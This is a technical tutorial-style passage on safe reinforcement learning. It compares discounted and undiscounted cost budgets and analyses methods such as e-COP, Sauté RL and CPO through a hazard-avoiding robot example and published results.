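A discount factor closer to 1 also slows the convergence of estimates that are computed from other estimates. If each round of updates computes a state's value from the current estimates for the next states, the error is only guaranteed to shrink to $\gamma$ times its previous size. Halving it can take 69 rounds at $\gamma = 0.99$, 693 at 0.999 and 6,931 at 0.9999. If every episode lasts 1,000 steps and the state includes the step number, 1,000 rounds are enough at any discount factor, because no costs follow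 the last step.

*Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) argues that an infinite discounted sum can even overstate the total cost over a finite number of steps. If the discount factor is close enough to 1 and the horizon is short enough, the costs after the horizon can make up for the discounting before it, although the paper calls this argument heuristic. For a constant cost per step, the infinite discounted sum is at least the total over $T$ steps when $T \le 1/(1-\gamma)$, which for 1,000 steps requires a discount factor of at least 0.999. The argument works only if costs continue after the horizon, so it doesn't apply to a robot that stops at step 1,000.

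A higher discount factor does not always help a robot that runs forever, either. The robot that slowly leaves for the loading bay exceeds its average-cost limit at every discount factor below 1.

### Limiting the cost from every step onwards

Instead of applying a discounted limit only at the start, the designer can apply it again at every step, with the discounting starting afresh each time. Define the *onward discounted cost* at step $t$ as

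$$V_t = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{k=t}^{T-1}\gamma^{k-t}c_k\right], \qquad V_T = 0.$$

$V_0$ is the ordinary discounted cost. The onward cost at any step is the expected cost of that step plus $\gamma$ times the onward cost at the next, so $\mathbb{E}_\pi[c_t] = V_t - \gamma V_{t+1}$. Adding this up over the episode gives

$$J_T(\pi) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(V_t - \gamma V_{t+1}) = V_0 + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}V_t.$$

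In other words, the episode cost is the discounted cost from the start plus a small share of the discounted cost from every later step. If none of the onward costs exceeds $L$, then

$$J_T(\pi) \le L\,\bigl(1 + (1-\gamma)(T-1)\bigr).$$

In the running example the factor multiplying $L$ is 10.99, so the robot stays within its budget if its discounted cost from every step onward is at most $25/10.99 \approx 2.27$. This limit is slightly below the rate rule's 2.5, but it works regardless of when the costs occur. The robot with a dangerous second half exceeds it, because its discounted cost from step 500 onward is 99.3. A robot with a steady hazard rate can average 22.7 hazard steps per episode, about 91% of the budget, compared with 0.011 hazard steps under the worst-case rule.

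The same limit works for a robot that never stops. If we extend the onward sums indefinitely and divide the total by the number of steps, the average cost is at most $(1-\gamma)L$. A limit of 2.5 therefore keeps the average cost at or below 0.025. It also rules out the slow departure for the loading bay, because the onward cost there is 100.

The drawback is that the robot can't save up its budget. If it is certain to spend three steps in a row in hazards, it exceeds the limit of 2.27, wherever those steps come in the episode and even if it touches no other hazard. Raising the discount factor to 0.999 raises $L$ to 12.5, which allows 12 hazard steps in a row, but a robot that touches hazards at a steady rate could then average only about 20 hazard steps per episode.

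The derivation above only needs the onward cost at each step to be within the limit on average. Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, study a stricter requirement, in which the onward cost must be within a threshold after every *history*, meaning every sequence of states and actions the policy could produce. The threshold $\theta(s)$ can differ between states, and setting it to 2.27 everywhere would keep the robot within its episode budget.

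Conditioning on the history also rules out the policy that randomises only once, before setting off. That policy can meet an ordinary limit but fails Gan and Mandal's requirement, because a robot that has started on the risky course has a future cost close to 100. The requirement still allows the robot to take the risky action with a small probability at every step, because past bad luck doesn't raise the expected future cost.

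Under the stricter requirement, the best policy may need memory. Gan and Mandal give an example in which the process starts in one of two states with equal probability, moves to a third and then ends. In the third state, one action earns 1 and costs 1, and the other does nothing. The threshold is 0 for the first starting state and 1 for the other two states. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, so it must always do nothing and earns 0. A policy with memory can take the rewarding action when the process began in the second starting state, which is worth $\gamma/2$, or 0.495 at a discount factor of 0.99.

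Using one threshold everywhere doesn't remove the problem. If all three thresholds are 1 but the first starting state costs 1, a process that began there has again used its whole budget.

Restricting the search to stationary policies also makes it harder. Gan and Mandal prove that finding even an approximately best stationary policy is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it efficiently in every case unless P = NP. They prove this by building a process in which the action at each of several states sets a variable in a logical formula to true or false. Finding a near-optimal policy would then show whether any assignment makes the formula true.

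Policies with memory are easier to find. Gan and Mandal's method, *value-set iteration*, stores for each state the set of reward and cost pairs that a feasible policy could achieve from there. It starts with sets that are too large and, in each round, removes pairs whose cost exceeds the threshold and pairs that no choice of action can produce from those remaining at the next states. The robot then needs to remember only its current target pair, which it updates after every move. Chow and Pavone's method also carries the remaining limit from state to state, but in value-set iteration every new target must also respect the threshold of the state the robot has reached.

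The method rounds the pairs to a grid so that it finishes in finite time. The required spacing shrinks in proportion to $1-\gamma$, while the range of possible values grows as $1/(1-\gamma)$. For a fixed discount factor, the running time is polynomial in the size of the problem and the desired accuracy. But keeping the reward within 0.1 of the best and any violation to at most 0.1 requires, under the general guarantee, about 160 billion grid points per state at $\gamma = 0.99$ and ten thousand times as many at $\gamma = 0.999$.

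Gan and Mandal's program searches directly for the corners of each set instead of checking every point. They report results for a problem with 4 states and 5 actions, which took 37 rounds. The method also needs a known model, and its grid grows exponentially with the number of costs, so it is still far from able to control a robot with continuous position and speed.

From some states, no policy can meet a limit on future cost. Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, give the example of a vehicle that can brake at no more than 5 metres per second squared. At 20 metres per second it needs 40 metres to stop, so it can't avoid hitting an obstacle 30 metres ahead. Their algorithm limits the discounted cost from each start state separately, except for states where no policy can meet the limit. A neural network learns a Lagrange multiplier for each state, and a multiplier that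 keeps growing indicates that the limit can't be met from that state.

Gan and Mandal make no such exception, so the robot may not take any action that could lead to a hopeless state. A designer would want this rule for a car that can slow down in time. But if every available action carries a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the problem has no solution.

Ma and colleagues report fewer violations and higher rewards than earlier methods on several tasks. The higher rewards must come from better learning rather than from the constraint itself. They prove that when the limit can be met from every start state, any policy that meets it from each one also meets it on average. Requiring a policy to meet the limit from every start state therefore allows no more policies than requiring it to do so on average, so the best possible reward can't be higher.

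### Discounting the reward but not the cost

The designer can avoid converting the budget by discounting only the reward. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a discounted reward and requires the undiscounted sum of costs to stay within a budget on average. Because this constraint still permits isolated unsafe actions, the paper adds a check on every action, with a threshold that depends on the remaining budget and time.

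Using two discount factors changes which policies are best. In the one-state example with a budget of 25 over 1,000 steps, the best stationary policy takes the risky action with probability 0.025 at every step, for a discounted reward of 2.5. The robot can earn 22.2 by taking the risky action on each of the first 25 steps and never again, because every risky step uses the same amount of budget but earlier rewards are discounted less.

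The Lagrangian shows the general pattern. With a multiplier $\lambda$ on the undiscounted cost, an action at step $t$ contributes

$$\gamma^t r - \lambda c = \gamma^t\bigl(r - \lambda\gamma^{-t}c\bigr).$$

The immediate reward needed to justify one unit of cost rises by about 1% a step. In the example $\lambda$ is about 0.78, so the robot would need a reward of about 18,000 on the last step. The best policy therefore grows more cautious over time, even if nothing in the room has changed. Feinberg and Shwartz proved a related result for finite models that run forever and use several discount factors, all below 1. If a feasible policy exists, there is an optimal one that may change from step to step at first but after some point is stationary and deterministic.

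A robot can follow such a policy only if its state includes the step number. If the model is known, a linear program can then find the best policy, using a separate share for each combination of step, state and action. For a room with 100 squares and 5 actions, the program has 500,000 unknowns for an episode of 1,000 steps, compared with 500 for the ordinary discounted program.

With separate discount factors, discounting no longer misstates the safety budget, but it can still misstate the reward. Suppose the risky action earns 1 in the first half of the episode and 3 in the second. A designer who values late rewards as much as early ones would want the robot to wait and earn 75. The robot instead uses its budget immediately and earns 25, because a reward of 3 at step 500 has a discounted value of only 0.02.

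In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) train an agent that keeps an undiscounted record of the cost so far but discounts its estimate of the cost to come. They also tried a record that matches the discounting by dividing the running total by $\gamma$ at every step, but it performed substantially worse than every other variant they tested. They suggest one likely reason is that early costs grow exponentially in such a record. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a hazard step at the start would count as about 23,000 by the end of a 1,000-step episode. They also point out that the limits in standard benchmarks apply to undiscounted cost, which the undiscounted record tracks directly.

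They have no theory to explain why the mixture works, but a simple calculation suggests one reason. Suppose that at every step the robot adds the cost it has already incurred to the discounted cost it expects, and picks the steady hazard rate that brings the sum to 25. It starts with a hazard probability of 0.25, which would lead to 250 hazard steps if it kept that rate. But each hazard step adds its full, undiscounted cost to the total and lowers the rate the robot can choose next. The expected total cost after $t$ steps is $25(1-0.99^t)$, which never exceeds the budget but reaches about 63% of it in the first 100 steps.

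## Constraining the total cost of an episode directly

A designer who allows 25 hazard steps per episode can skip the conversion and limit the undiscounted sum of the costs to 25. This makes the policy more complicated, because the best action now depends on how many steps are left. If the budget must hold in every episode, the best action can also depend on how many hazard steps the robot has already taken.

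### Why the time left matters

Suppose all the parcels are on the far side of a strip of hazards that takes five steps to cross. Once across, the robot delivers a parcel every 20 steps. With $m$ steps left, crossing lets it deliver $(m-5)/20$ parcels and adds five hazard steps. If the Lagrange multiplier is one parcel per hazard step, crossing is worthwhile only with more than 105 steps left. The robot should therefore cross if it reaches the strip at step 200, but not if it gets there at step 950.

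If the model is known, the designer can find the best policy for a given multiplier $\lambda$ by working back from the end. Let $V_t(s)$ be the most that the robot can expect to earn from state $s$ at step $t$ onwards, after subtracting $\lambda$ times the cost. Then

$$V_T(s) = 0, \qquad V_t(s) = \max_a \Bigl[ r(s,a) - \lambda c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V_{t+1}(s') \Bigr].$$

The calculation needs no discount factor because it stops after 1,000 rounds. Each step has its own values, so the best action in a given state can change from step to step. The designer adjusts $\lambda$ until the expected episode cost meets the budget, and the robot may have to randomise between tied actions.

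If the budget limits only the average total cost over episodes, the robot doesn't need to remember the cost it has already incurred. As in the discounted problem, a policy without memory can match the expected reward and cost of any policy with memory, but here the policy must know the step number.

### How e-COP updates a policy

Working back through every state is impossible for a robot with a continuous position and speed. In *e-COP*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2024) train neural networks to maximise the undiscounted reward of an episode while keeping its expected undiscounted cost within a limit. They overstate the case when they say that the best policy for an episodic problem always changes with time. In the one-state example, a policy that takes the risky action with probability 0.025 at every step stays the same throughout and earns 25, the most any policy can earn within an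 expected budget of 25.

Their method relies on a formula for the difference between two policies. Let $V_t^\pi(s)$ be the expected reward from state $s$ at step $t$ to the end of the episode under the current policy $\pi$. The *advantage* of an action is the expected gain from taking it once and then returning to $\pi$, compared with following $\pi$ throughout:

$$A_t^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\,V_{t+1}^\pi(s') - V_t^\pi(s).$$

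If $J(\pi)$ is the expected reward of an episode, a new policy $\pi'$ with the same starting states satisfies

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\bigl[A_t^\pi(s_t,a_t)\bigr].$$

This follows from adding up the advantages along a run of the new policy. Each $V_{t+1}^\pi$ cancels against the next term, and the value after the last step is 0, so the sum is the total reward of the run minus $V_0^\pi(s_0)$. The total reward averages to $J(\pi')$, and $V_0^\pi(s_0)$ averages to $J(\pi)$. The same cancellation gives a discounted version in which the term for step $t$ is weighted by $\gamma^t$. Without discounting, an improvement on the last step counts as much as one on the first.

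The formula also works for costs. The new policy's expected episode cost equals the current policy's plus the sum of the cost advantages, so the algorithm can predict the new cost in the same units as the budget.

The expectation is over states that the new policy visits, which nobody can observe before running it. Instead, Agnihotri and colleagues use the states that the current policy visited. They weight each action by the ratio of its new probability to its old one and limit how far this ratio can move from 1, as proximal policy optimization (PPO) does. The prediction is therefore reliable only for small changes to the policy.

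The policy has separate parameters for each step of the episode. After collecting data, the algorithm updates them from the last step back to the first. At step $t$, it starts from the parameters just computed for step $t+1$ and changes them slightly to improve a loss that covers step $t$ and all later steps.

To enforce the limit, let $\Psi$ be the predicted episode cost minus the limit. The algorithm adds a *damped penalty* to the loss:

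$$\frac{\beta}{2}\left(\max\left\{0,\ \Psi + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right\}^2 - \frac{\lambda^2}{\beta^2}\right).$$

When $\Psi$ is above $-\lambda/\beta$, the penalty equals $\lambda\Psi + \beta\Psi^2/2$, the usual Lagrangian term plus a quadratic term. With $\lambda = 2$ and $\beta = 5$, it starts to push the cost down once the cost is within 0.4 of the limit. A penalty that starts only at the limit can make the cost swing back and forth across it during training. After each round of training, the algorithm changes $\lambda$ by $\beta$ times the measured excess over the limit, but never lowers $\lambda$ below 0.

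Agnihotri and colleagues prove that for large enough $\beta$ and $\lambda$, the penalised problem has the same solutions as the constrained one. Nobody knows in advance how large $\beta$ must be, so the algorithm multiplies it by a fixed factor when violations are too large, until $\beta$ reaches a cap. The proof applies to the exact optimisation problem, which a neural network trained on samples solves only approximately.

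### Does dropping the discount explain e-COP's results?

Agnihotri and colleagues tested e-COP on eight simulated tasks, some of them based on Safety Gym, with episodes of 200 steps. Each result is the mean of five runs of 500 episodes. They compared e-COP with seven algorithms designed for discounted costs, using the discount factor that worked best for each. The listed factors are 0.99 or 0.995.

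The table compares e-COP with the baseline that had the highest reward among those whose mean cost stayed within the limit. PPO-Lagrangian is PPO with a learned multiplier, and FOCOPS, P3O and PCPO are other algorithms for constrained policies.

| Task | Cost limit | e-COP: reward | e-COP: cost | Best baseline within the limit | Its reward | Its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 20 | 1,652.5 | 17.3 | FOCOPS | 1,734.1 | 19.7 |
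| Point Circle | 10 | 110.5 | 9.8 | P3O | 89.1 | 9.9 |
| Ant Circle | 10 | 198.6 | 9.8 | P3O | 182.6 | 9.8 |
| Point Reach | 25 | 81.5 | 24.5 | PCPO | 73.2 | 24.9 |
| Ant Reach | 25 | 70.8 | 24.2 | P3O | 73.6 | 24.8 |
| Grid | 75 | 258.1 | 71.3 | PPO-Lagrangian | 276.3 | 71.8 |
| Bottleneck | 50 | 345.1 | 49.7 | PPO-Lagrangian | 298.3 | 41.4 |
| Navigation | 10 and 25 | 217.6 | 9.6 and 23.7 | PPO-Lagrangian | 175.1 | 9.9 and 22.3 |

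e-COP stayed within the limit on average in every task and earned the most in five of the eight. The 95% confidence intervals are clearly apart in only two of those five, Point Circle and Navigation. The paper is also inconsistent about Navigation, because an appendix gives the limits as 25 and 20, and e-COP's second cost would exceed the latter. CPO earned more than e-COP in three tasks but exceeded the limit in all of them, with costs of 33.3 and 35.1 against 25, and 54.3 against 50.

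These results don't show that dropping the discount is why e-COP did better, because e-COP also has separate parameters for each step and a new penalty, and no experiment changes only the discount factor. The experiments on $\beta$ suggest that the penalty matters a great deal. On Point Circle with a limit of 20, e-COP earned 168.6 when $\beta$ started at 5 and could grow, but 150.5 when it stayed at 5, while P3O earned 162.4. On Ant Reach, where $\beta$ started at 10, e-COP earned 65.2 when $\beta$ could grow and 53.2 when it was fixed, while P3O earned 61.1. With a fixed $\beta$, the undiscounted e-COP therefore earned less in both tasks than P3O, which uses a discount.

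The baselines' costs also suggest that discounting did not misstate the budget much here. At a discount factor of 0.99, a steady cost over 200 steps has a discounted sum of about 43% of its total, so an algorithm that limited that sum to 10 would allow an episode cost of about 23. The baselines' costs in the two tasks with a single limit of 10 were between 9.3 and 10.2, so in practice the limit must have applied to something close to the episode cost. A fairer test would run e-COP with and without a discount, preferably in episodes much longer than the effective horizon.

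### A budget for every episode

e-COP limits the average over episodes, so a single episode can still exceed the budget. In the running example, a robot that enters a hazard with probability 0.025 at every step exceeds 25 hazard steps in about 45% of episodes.

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example in which the best action depends on which of the two kinds of budget applies. The budget is 0.5 and there are two actions. The first always costs 0.5 and leads to a reward of 0.5. The second costs 0 or 1 with equal probability and leads to a reward of 0.8.

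The second action has an expected cost of 0.5, so it meets a budget on expected cost and is the better choice under that constraint. Chen and colleagues instead end an episode as soon as its cost exceeds the budget. Under that rule, the second action loses its reward half the time and is worth 0.4, so the first action is better.

Ending the episode suits a game in which the player runs out of energy, but it doesn't guarantee that the robot stays within the budget. If the first action earned only 0.3, the best policy would take the second and exceed the budget in half of all episodes. When exceeding the budget is itself the harm, the designer must rule it out regardless of the reward.

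A budget for every episode can also require the robot to remember its spending. Suppose the budget is again 0.5 and the first step costs 0 or 0.5 with equal chance. The robot then chooses between a free action that earns 0.5 and one that costs 0.5 and earns 1. It should take the second if it still has its whole budget and the first if it has nothing left. This earns 0.75 on average and never exceeds the budget. (In Chen and colleagues' original version the first step costs 0 or 1, but a robot that has paid 1 is already over the budget, so it has no choice left to make.)

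A robot that doesn't know what cost it has already incurred could choose between the two actions by tossing a coin. It would also earn 0.75 on average, with an expected cost of 0.5, but a quarter of its episodes would cost 1. Memory therefore doesn't help under an expected budget. Under the strict budget, a robot without memory would always have to take the zero-cost action and would earn only 0.5.

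Sometimes the strict budget reduces reward very little. Suppose each risky action earns a reward of 1 and has a 50% chance of incurring a cost of 1. If the expected cost must not exceed 25, the robot can take 50 risky actions in an episode. If the actual cost must never exceed 25, a robot that follows a fixed timetable can take only 25, since every one of them might incur a cost. But a robot that tracks its costs can continue until they reach 25, which takes 50 risky actions on average.

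The robot can also use its count to spread the risk over the episode. The simplest rule divides the remaining budget by the number of steps left. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* uses a similar but less crude threshold. In the original one-state example, a robot with $b$ units of budget and $m$ steps left could take the risky action with probability $b/m$. This probability starts at $25/1{,}000 = 0.025$. After 500 steps, it is 0.04 if the robot has used 5 units and 0.002 if it has used 24.

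Under this rule, every episode has exactly 25 hazard steps. The probability drops to 0 when the budget runs out and rises to 1 if the remaining budget equals the number of steps left. The chance of a hazard at each step, averaged over episodes, is 0.025, the same as for the robot that ignores its count. The two robots therefore have the same expected episode cost and the same discounted cost, although the robot that ignores its count exceeds the budget in 45% of episodes and the other never does.

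### Adding the remaining budget to the state

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) turns the strict problem into an ordinary one by adding the remaining budget to the robot's state. The idea comes from control theory, and "Sauté" is short for "safety augmented". Because costs are never negative, a robot's total cost stays over the budget once it has passed it. Staying within the budget at the end of the episode is therefore the same as staying within it at every step.

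The remaining budget $z_t$ starts at the full budget $B$, and each step updates it:

$$z_0 = B, \qquad z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma_c},$$

where $\gamma_c$ is the discount factor for costs. With $\gamma_c = 1$, each hazard step simply subtracts 1. The new value depends only on the old one and the cost just incurred, so the enlarged state $(s_t, z_t)$ still has the Markov property.

The method then changes the reward. Written for an agent that maximises reward, the new reward is

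$$\tilde r_t = \begin{cases} r(s_t,a_t) & \text{if } z_t \ge 0,\\ -n & \text{if } z_t < 0,\end{cases}$$

with a penalty $n$ that the designer chooses. A robot with a budget of 25 earns its normal reward through its 25th hazard step. After the 26th, $z$ is −1, and every later step earns $-n$. No separate constraint remains, so the designer can add these changes to the simulator and train the robot with almost any standard algorithm.

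Sootla and colleagues prove, under mild continuity conditions, that Bellman's equation holds for the enlarged problem and that the best policy depends only on the state and the remaining budget. If the penalty is infinite and some policy still has a finite expected loss, the best policy stays within the budget with probability 1. As a finite penalty grows, the optimal values approach those for an infinite penalty. With any finite penalty, though, the robot may still accept a small chance of going over budget for enough reward.

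A discount can enter this method in two places. The first is the division by $\gamma_c$, which makes the remaining budget grow at every step without a cost. At $\gamma_c = 0.99$, a robot that avoids every hazard for 500 steps sees its budget grow from 25 to about 3,800, enough to spend the rest of the episode in hazards. This is the same discounted limit as before, applied to every episode. Sootla and colleagues avoid the problem by setting $\gamma_c$ to 1 in their experiments. Moghimi and Ávila Pires's poor results with a rescaled running total support this choice.

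The second place where discounting enters is the ordinary discount on reward, which also applies to the penalty. Suppose a shortcut earns reward immediately but makes the robot exceed its budget 700 steps later. A penalty of 200 on each of the remaining 300 steps adds up to 60,000, but with a discount factor of 0.99 it is worth only about 17 when the robot chooses. A robot that gains 20 from the shortcut would take it. The budget is still 25 hazard steps, but the penalty may be too weak to keep the robot within it. A larger penalty would help, if the learning algorithm can handle it.

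### What the Sauté experiments show

Sootla and colleagues tested the method on two pendulum tasks, a robot arm and two modified Safety Gym tasks, with five random seeds for each. On the single-pendulum task, every test episode stayed within the budget when they added the method to PPO and two other standard algorithms. Versions that constrained only the average cost exceeded the budget in some episodes.

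The difference is clearest in one Safety Gym task, where a simple robot with a budget of 20 must reach a goal near a hazardous area. The table gives results from training. TRPO is trust region policy optimization, another standard algorithm.

| Method | Reward | Mean cost | 90th percentile of cost | 99th percentile of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO without a constraint | 2.89 | 16.18 | 52.00 | 55.08 |
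| TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 2.96 | 19.21 | 52.00 | 55.05 |
| CPO | 2.93 | 17.92 | 52.00 | 58.04 |
| Limit on the average cost of the worst episodes | 2.90 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 33.02 |
| Sauté TRPO | 2.77 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

CPO and the Lagrangian method both kept the average cost below 20, but at least one episode in ten cost 52 or more. Even unconstrained TRPO met the average budget, so the constraint put little pressure on either method to change the robot's behaviour. Sauté earned about 4% less than unconstrained TRPO and avoided the hazard in at least 99% of episodes. Its mean cost was 0.19, so the remaining episodes must have cost at least 19 on average, and Sootla and colleagues report that a few episodes in their tests exceeded the budget.

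These experiments also don't isolate the effect of discounting, because the Sauté versions and the baselines differed in both the cost discount factor (1 for Sauté, 0.99 by default for the baselines) and the kind of budget. The robot-arm results suggest that the kind of budget mattered more. CPO's average cost there was 9.95 against a budget of 10, so discounting had not pushed the average over the limit, but its 99th percentile was 13.18, compared with 9.12 for Sauté.

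Without the changed reward, the double-pendulum policy behaved much like unconstrained TRPO. With the changed reward but without the remaining budget in its state, the policy was overcautious, leaving part of the budget unused and earning less reward. Removing the budget from the state mattered less in the single-pendulum task, where every episode started from nearly the same position and the robot used its budget at about the same time in each.

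The size of the penalty had a moderate effect. In the double-pendulum task, the average reward rose from 74.9 with a penalty of 0 to 84.0 with a penalty of 1,000, then fell to 76.4 with a penalty of 100,000. Sootla and colleagues attribute the problems with very large penalties to numerical difficulties. A penalty of 0 still discourages overruns, because the robot earns no reward after one.

Since the budget is only the starting value of $z$, one policy can work with several budgets. Policies trained with a budget of 60 performed about as well at 40 and 80 as policies trained for those budgets, though a few episodes exceeded the budget. Choosing a random budget between 5 and 100 for each training episode reduced these overruns.

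### Raising the budget during training

Sauté doesn't prevent violations while the robot is still learning. Four of the same researchers address this with a method called Simmer, which starts training with a small budget and gradually raises it to the real one (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022, *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*). They had noticed that smaller budgets usually led to smaller bursts of cost early in training.

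The designer provides a list of increasing budgets, and the algorithm adjusts the current budget after each round of training. One version uses a *PI controller*, a standard engineering tool. It compares the last round's cost with the planned budget, then changes the current budget in proportion to the latest difference and to the sum of recent differences. A cap limits each change. The other version learns when to move up or down the list, with rewards for lowering the budget after an unsafe round and for raising it after a very safe one.

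Both versions reduced the number of episodes over the budget in the single-pendulum task. The PI controller did better, though it relies more on the designer's schedule. In Safety Gym, Sootla and colleagues raised the budget from 10 to 25 in steps of 5. Simmer earned about as much reward as the same Lagrangian method without the schedule, and its costs during training were generally lower. It needs more data because it effectively trains a series of policies, and it doesn't eliminate the first burst of violations.

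Sootla and colleagues also argue that the robot often needs its remaining budget in the state even when only the average cost matters. In their example, two safe paths through a hazard cross in the middle. A robot that switches paths at the crossing can exceed the budget, so it needs to know which path it took to get there. The argument is good when the budget is strict, but under an expected budget, a policy that knows the step number can do equally well without knowing the remaining budget.

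Their experiments do show that including the remaining budget in the state makes learning easier. In the single-pendulum task, PPO with a Lagrange multiplier had trouble converging without this information, but with it and the same settings, PPO almost never exceeded the average limit. They suggest that one likely reason is that the state then indicates throughout the episode how close the robot is to a violation.

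### Why strict budgets can be hard to plan for

Adding the remaining budget to the state makes the problem larger. A room with 100 squares and an episode of 1,000 steps has 100,000 combinations of square and step. With a budget of 25 and costs of 0 or 1, the remaining budget has 26 possible values before an overrun, which gives 2.6 million combinations. If costs are measured in thousandths, there are about 2.5 billion. Four separate costs of 0 or 1, each with a budget of 25, would multiply the original 100,000 by $26^4$, or about 457,000.

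Chen and colleagues show that a robot can learn the distribution of costs once for each state and action and use it at every budget level, because the cost of an action doesn't depend on how much budget is left. Their bound on the reward lost during learning therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of budget levels. The time needed to calculate the policy still grows exponentially with the number of costs.

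*Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2024) studies a constraint that the running total cost must never exceed the budget, with probability 1. This is the same as a budget on every episode's total cost when costs can't be negative, and stricter when they can. An electric car that uses 100 units of charge, one per step, and later regains them has a total cost of 0, but it breaks an anytime budget of 25 on its 26th step.

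They prove that some optimal policies never randomise, provided the policy can depend on the accumulated cost. But finding even a useful approximation to the best policy is NP-hard in general. The *knapsack problem*, where the aim is to pack the most valuable set of items into a bag with a weight limit, illustrates the difficulty. Suppose the robot has a budget of 10 and can choose from three detours, with costs of 6, 5 and 5 and rewards of 7, 5 and 5. Under the strict budget, its best choice is the two detours that cost 5 each, for a total reward of 10. With many detours that differ in cost and reward, finding the best combination can be very hard.

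A budget on expected cost makes this choice easy. The robot takes the detours in order of reward per unit of cost, and randomizes the last one to use up the remaining budget. It always makes the first detour and makes one of the others in 80% of episodes. This earns an expected reward of 11 at an expected cost of 10, but the robot exceeds the budget in 80% of episodes.

McMahan and Zhu show that the strict problem is manageable when costs need only a few digits of precision, as in the running example, where each cost is 0 or 1. For costs that need more digits, they give efficient approximations that achieve the optimal reward but may exceed the budget slightly, as long as no single cost is too large.

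Chen and colleagues explain why rounding the costs can fail when no overrun is allowed. Suppose a robot has $b$ units left and three actions, with costs just below $b$, exactly $b$ and just above $b$, and rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. A tiny change in the remaining budget can then double the best possible reward or reduce it to 0. They suggest allowing a total overrun of up to $\delta$, so that each step of a $T$-step episode can tolerate an error of $\delta/T$. To keep the overrun to at most one hazard step in a 1,000-step episode, the cost of each step would have to be accurate to 0.001.

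## What safe reinforcement learning trains on and what it is judged by

In the e-COP experiments, algorithms designed for discounted cost kept their episode costs close to undiscounted limits. This is possible because a learning algorithm uses cost at several points in training and can leave it undiscounted at some of them.

### Where cost enters the training loop

A typical algorithm runs its current policy for a batch of episodes and records the cost of every step. It then trains a *cost critic*, a neural network that estimates the cost still to come from each state. The algorithm uses these estimates to compute the *policy gradient*, the direction in which a small change to the policy improves the objective fastest. If it uses a learned Lagrange multiplier, it also compares some measure of cost with the limit and raises or lowers the multiplier. Finally, the researchers choose which cost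 to report.

Critics usually discount, because this makes their estimates more stable. The multiplier doesn't need a critic. It depends on one number per batch, the average episode cost, which the algorithm can get by adding up the recorded costs and dividing by the number of episodes. Suppose a batch has 30 episodes and the robot enters a hazard with probability 0.025 at each step, independently of other steps. The average episode cost is then usually within about one hazard step of its true value of 25.

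Three well-known algorithms illustrate the possible combinations. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced CPO, and *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2019) introduced RCPO. Ray and colleagues tested the third, PPO-Lagrangian, in Safety Gym.

| | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian in Safety Gym | RCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost critic and policy gradient | Discounted | Not stated | Discounted |
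| Cost that sets the multiplier | Discounted | Not stated, but probably episode cost | The constrained quantity itself, such as average torque |
| Limit | 0.1 to 10, on discounted cost | 25, on episode cost | 25% average torque in the robot tasks |
| Reported cost | Discounted | Episode cost, and cost per step over all of training | Average torque |
| Discount factor | 0.995 | Not stated | 0.99 |
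| Episode length | 15 to 1,000 steps | 1,000 steps | Not stated |

### When the limit applies to discounted cost

CPO tries to keep the policy within its limit throughout training, as well as at the end. At each update it looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward whose predicted cost meets the limit:

$$J_\gamma(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[A^{\pi_k}_{c}(s,a)\bigr] \le d.$$

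Here $\pi_k$ is the current policy and $A^{\pi_k}_{c}$ is its advantage for discounted cost. As in e-COP, the prediction uses states that the current policy visits, but it weights the state at step $t$ in proportion to $\gamma^t$. The prediction is reliable only for small policy changes, so a second condition limits the size of each update.

At every update, CPO replaces the reward and cost with linear approximations and solves the resulting problem, which gives a new multiplier. If no small update is predicted to meet the limit, the update only reduces the cost and leaves the reward out.

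The discount factor of 0.995 gives an effective horizon of 200 steps. The last column of the table shows the total cost each limit would allow if costs came at a steady rate.

| Task | Steps in a run | Limit on discounted cost | Total cost allowed at a steady rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Gather | 15 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Point-Circle | 50 to 65 | 5 | 5.6 to 5.8 |
| Ant-Gather | 500 | 0.2 | 0.54 |
| Ant-Circle | 500 | 10 | 27 |
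| Humanoid-Circle | 1,000 | 10 | 50 |

Discounting makes little difference in the two tasks with short runs, but in Humanoid-Circle the total cost can be five times the limit. A simulated humanoid earns reward for running in a circle that extends beyond the safe zone, and every step outside the zone costs 1. The fivefold figure assumes that cost builds up at a steady rate, which is a reasonable approximation because a humanoid running laps leaves the zone at regular intervals. If the unsafe steps all came at the end of the run, the last 427 steps could be unsafe and their discounted cost would still be under the limit.

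The published results would not show either excess, because the learning curves plot a discounted sum, which Achiam and colleagues call the constraint return. In every task except Point-Gather, they also added a cost for the estimated probability of entering an unsafe state in the near future. By this measure CPO stayed close to its limits, while a baseline with a learned multiplier often overshot or became too cautious.

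These experiments fairly test whether CPO can enforce a discounted limit, but a limit of 10 doesn't mean that the humanoid spends at most ten steps outside the safe zone.

### When the multiplier responds to the measured cost

RCPO separates the cost that guides the policy from the cost that the designer limits. Its critic and policy use the discounted sum of $r - \lambda c$, but it updates the multiplier $\lambda$ by measuring the limited quantity itself and comparing it with the limit. The critic learns fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier slowest, so $\lambda$ is almost constant while the policy adapts to it.

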